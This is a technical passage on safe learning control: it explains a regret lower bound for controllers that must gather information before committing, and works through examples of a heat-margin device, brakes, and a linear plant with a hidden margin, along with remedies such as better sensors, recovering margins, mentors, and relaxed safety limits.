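Saligrama's general theorem turns this shortage of information into a loss. It compares a target model, here the healthy device, with an alternative, here the worn one, and applies to every controller that is safe under both. It uses three main quantities:

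- I is the largest KL divergence available before commitment.
- α is the highest probability with which a safe controller commits when the alternative is true. If commitment always breaks a limit, α is at most η.
- G is the part of the target's reward that the controller can only earn by committing.

In its simplest form, the theorem states that when the target is true

regret ≥ G (½ e^(−I) − α) − ζ

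where ζ is a correction for runs that break a limit. In the example it is only 0.001.

The formula follows from treating commitment as the outcome of a statistical test. The controller can make two errors, committing on a worn device or failing to commit on a healthy one. By the *Bretagnolle–Huber inequality*, the probabilities of these errors sum to at least ½ e^(−I). If the probability of the first error is at most α, the probability of the second is at least ½ e^(−I) − α, and the controller loses G each time the second error occurs.

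With I = 0.25, half of e^(−0.25) is 0.389, and multiplying by G = 955 gives an expected loss of at least about 372 on a healthy device. The bound stays positive until I reaches about 13.1 nats, more than fifty times the 0.25 nats available.

The figure of 372 is far too low because the inequality is loose. With the exact form of the theorem, the controller fails to commit on at least 97.3% of healthy devices, and the loss is at least 929.

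One can also calculate the loss directly. Suppose the controller uses the whole allowance on two full-power readings. Their sum averages 1 for a worn device and 0 for a healthy one, with a standard deviation of 1.41. If the controller may commit on at most one worn device in a million, it can commit only when the sum is below −5.7. A healthy device produces such a sum about once in 38,000 tests. Dividing the allowance among the commands differently would not improve these odds, because the information depends only on the sum of the squared commands. The expected loss is therefore about 955, nearly the whole gap.

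Saligrama's paper is a preprint from July 2026, and nobody appears to have published a reply or an independent check as of early October. The direct calculation confirms the conclusion for this device without relying on the general theorem. The theorem doesn't require linear dynamics or Gaussian noise, so it is useful for plants where such a calculation is impossible. To apply it, an engineer has to work out what counts as commitment and find bounds on the three quantities, which may be difficult for a real machine.

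### Waiting longer or testing first

More time alone doesn't provide more evidence. Two hundred commands at a tenth of full power yield the same 0.25 nats as two at full power, and a command of zero yields nothing. The boat in an unknown wind could wait outside the channel and collect samples safely, but we can learn this device's condition only by giving it commands that might damage it.

A longer run makes the problem worse. Over a million rounds, the always-safe plan earns about 1,414, while an informed controller earns a million. The regret grows in proportion to T, but for a linear plant without limits it grows only as √T. If the permitted risk is 1/T², the evidence needed to commit also grows with T, while the available evidence stays at 0.25 nats.

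Testing the device in a separate phase doesn't help either. The squared commands in a safe test must also add up to 2 or less, so the test yields at most 0.25 nats of information. It uses margin that a worn device would need in operation. After two full-power tests, the controller will almost always have to send zeros for the remaining 998 rounds, so it earns 2 instead of 44.7.

Saligrama proves that, for a class of linear systems with Gaussian noise that includes this device, a schedule of test commands chosen in advance can collect as much information before commitment as any schedule that adapts to the readings.

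An unprotected test would distinguish healthy devices from worn ones, but it would need about 200 full-power readings, and a worn device would fail at the third. That many readings, which provide about 25 nats of evidence, are enough to commit on 99% of healthy devices and only one worn device in a million.

The size of the loss depends on the assumption that a healthy device never heats up. If a healthy device had θ = 0.1 instead of 0, even an informed controller could earn only 100 over 1,000 rounds, about 55 more than the always-safe plan. This gap would grow as √T rather than T, so the loss per round would shrink as the run got longer, but the controller would still lack the evidence to close the gap.

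### Brakes that can be tested again and again

Saligrama also gives an example in which safe learning succeeds. In each episode, a car starts at a distance D from a wall and drives toward it. The controller chooses the car's initial speed v, which is also the reward, and the car then brakes as hard as it can. Its deceleration θ is unknown but lies within a known range, and it needs a distance of v²/(2θ) to stop. After each stop, the controller receives a noisy measurement of θ.

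Suppose D = 1, θ is between 0.5 and 1.5, and its true value is 1. A controller that always assumes the weakest possible brakes enters at speed √(2 × 0.5) = 1, while one that knows θ enters at √(2 × 1) ≈ 1.41. Over 5,000 episodes, the cautious controller loses about 2,070 relative to the informed one.

The learning controller also starts at speed 1. It then replaces θ with the average of its measurements minus a safety margin. The margin is wide enough that, with high probability, the result never exceeds the true θ during the run. With measurement noise of 0.3 and a permitted risk of 1/T² for the whole run, the margin is 0.19 after 100 episodes and 0.06 after 1,000. If the average is accurate, the entry speed is 1.27 after 100 episodes and 1.37 after 1,000.

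The margin shrinks roughly as √(log T/t), and the loss in each episode is roughly proportional to the margin, so the regret over T episodes is of order √(T log T). The braking that keeps the car safe also provides the measurement, and it can be repeated without using anything up, so information grows with every episode.

Even here, the car would hit the wall half the time if the controller used the plain average of its measurements, as certainty equivalence recommends, because the average is too high half the time and any overestimate causes a collision. More measurements would make the collisions gentler but no less frequent. With a cautious first episode and certainty equivalence from then on, the probability of at least one collision within 11 episodes is 82%. Certainty equivalence worked well in the linear quadratic regulator because small errors in either direction worsened performance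 only slightly, but at a hard limit any error in the wrong direction is a violation.

The positive theorem applies when there is a single unknown number, engineers know which direction is cautious, the number stays fixed, and the system returns to a common state after each test. It would not cover brakes that lost some of their strength at every hard stop. Saligrama leaves open the cases between the heat-margin device and the ideal brakes, where safe information keeps growing, but more slowly than the length of the run. Even plentiful information may be useless if the controller cannot safely move to the better operating regime.

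### A linear plant with a hidden margin

The same obstacle can appear in linear regulation with a quadratic cost. In one of Saligrama's examples, a constant push w disturbs the state x, and the controller has two inputs, p and q, neither of which can be negative:

x(t+1) = ρ x(t) + w − p(t)

One of the two inputs also uses up a hidden margin, but the engineer doesn't know which. If it is q, the controller can use p to cancel the push forever, but if it is p, doing so will eventually exhaust the margin. The controller measures x exactly, but x gives no information about the margin. The only clue is a noisy reading of whichever input is using it up.

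Suppose ρ = 0.5, w = 1, the margin is 1, the inputs are at most 1, and the cost weights the state and the inputs equally. Without control, the state settles at 2 and the cost is 4 per step. Cancelling the push reduces the cost to 1 per step, but if p is the input that uses the margin, the controller can do this for only one step. With reading noise of standard deviation 1, the controller can collect about 1 nat of information before commitment. By the theorem, its long-run regret is then at least 0.55 per step when p is in fact harmless.

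The problem remains even when inputs can be positive or negative if the margin falls with the square of the input, because reversing an input then uses more margin instead of restoring it. Saligrama proves that regret grows in proportion to T in this version too.

This doesn't contradict the √T regret that Hutchinson and colleagues obtained for linear plants with limits. They assume a known controller under which the effects of each probe die out, and disturbances that affect every part of the state. Neither assumption holds here, because the margin never recovers from a probe and no disturbance reveals it.

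### Better sensors and margins that recover

Better learning algorithms cannot remove a limit on the available information, so engineers have to change the sensor, the device or the requirements. They can judge how large a change is needed from the 25 nats required to recognise 99% of healthy devices.

A more precise sensor is the most direct solution. Information is inversely proportional to the square of the noise, so a sensor with a tenth of the noise would provide 25 nats from the same two full-power commands. This is enough for a run of 1,000 rounds, but a longer run with a stricter risk limit would eventually need an even better sensor.

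Measuring something else can be more effective. Saligrama compares the original sensor with one that measures the remaining margin. After two full-power commands, a healthy device has a margin of 1 and a worn one has 0, and the difference persists while the device is idle. Even with noise of standard deviation 1, each idle reading adds half a nat of information, so about 50 readings are enough to tell the two apart. The controller can then run a healthy device at full power for the remaining 948 rounds. This requires a sensor that measures the margin directly and doesn't drift during those 50 rounds, since drift could make a worn device look healthy.

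The heat margin could also recover. Suppose the device regains 0.1 units per round, for example through a small fan. The controller can then safely use a command of about 0.45 in every round, even on a worn device. This alone raises the always-safe reward from 44.7 to about 450. The controller also gains 0.025 nats of information per round for as long as it runs. Collecting 25 nats would take 990 rounds, almost the entire run. In a run of 10,000 rounds, with the stricter risk limit that this length requires, the controller would need about 31.5 nats. Collecting them would take 1,250 rounds, or an eighth of the run. Recovery therefore makes learning possible, but the benefit may come too late in a short run.

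Sometimes the controller only needs to narrow down the possibilities. In a further example, one of eight components is drifting towards its limit. The controller can inspect one component per round for 36 rounds, then must choose which to protect. Protecting more components leaves less capacity for useful work. With a permitted risk of one in a million, Saligrama's simulated controller narrowed the list to 3.6 components on average and pinpointed the drifting one in only 11% of runs. It still earned 39% of the maximum reward, compared with 16% for a controller that protected all eight.

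### Evidence from elsewhere

Engineers could also run the 200 full-power tests on an expendable copy. This works if the copy shares the property being tested. Two devices of the same design may both overheat because of a design flaw, but a test on one doesn't reveal whether the other has worn out. Engineers need a bound on how much the two can differ, like the one Wendl and colleagues assume between their simulator and the real car.

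The bound on the difference between the copy's θ and the real device's θ has to be tight. Suppose the copy has θ = 0. If the bound is 0.01, the squared commands may add up to at most 100, and the always-safe reward is 316. If the bound is 0.001, the controller can safely run at full power for all 1,000 rounds.

Records of past operation can help in the same way. If someone ran this same device at full power for a hundred rounds without exhausting its heat margin, the device was not worn at the time. But that person took the risk that the controller now has to avoid, and the device may have become worn since.

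A learner can also get evidence from a human expert. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study a learner that can ask a mentor what to do. They show that, in general, any algorithm either keeps asking the mentor or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an algorithm could learn if there were no risk of catastrophe, their algorithm asks for help in a shrinking fraction of rounds as the run gets longer, and its regret also approaches zero.

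Ordinary regret bounds are too weak for this purpose because small risks in each round add up over a long run. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) therefore requires total regret, not just average regret per round, to approach zero as runs get longer. For the heat-margin device, the mentor might be a technician who can open the case and inspect the parts, though the device would be out of service for some time.

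### Permitting some violations

The remaining option is to relax the safety requirement. Raising the permitted risk for the whole run from one in a million to 5% would let the controller commit on about 17% of healthy devices. It would still lose at least 789 on average, which is only a modest improvement for a much greater risk of damage.

Saligrama's theorem doesn't cover a budget for the total amount of violation, because such a budget need not make commitment rare. In *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits*, Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022) consider problems such as choosing a mixture of drugs for each patient in a trial. The benefits and side effects depend linearly on the doses, with unknown coefficients. Methods that never exceed the limits on average side effects need to know a region of safe doses in advance, and their regret grows as √T.

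Chen and colleagues instead allow any mixture that could plausibly be safe. The regret grows only as the square of log T, but the total amount by which the side effects exceed their limits grows as √T. Ignoring constants, a million rounds would give a regret of about 190 instead of 1,000, and a total excess of 1,000, or an average of 0.001 per round. This approach may be acceptable when a slight excess does slight harm, but it makes less sense for a device that fails as soon as its margin is gone.

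Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, count the unsafe trials a learner needs to identify unsafe actions. In their simplest problem, some actions cause damage with a fixed probability, and the learner drops an action the first time it causes damage. If an unsafe action causes damage one time in ten, the learner tries it ten times on average before dropping it. With five such actions, it makes 50 unsafe trials on average, and five of them cause damage. An operator with a large fleet may be able to accept five broken devices, which is impossible for an operator with only one.
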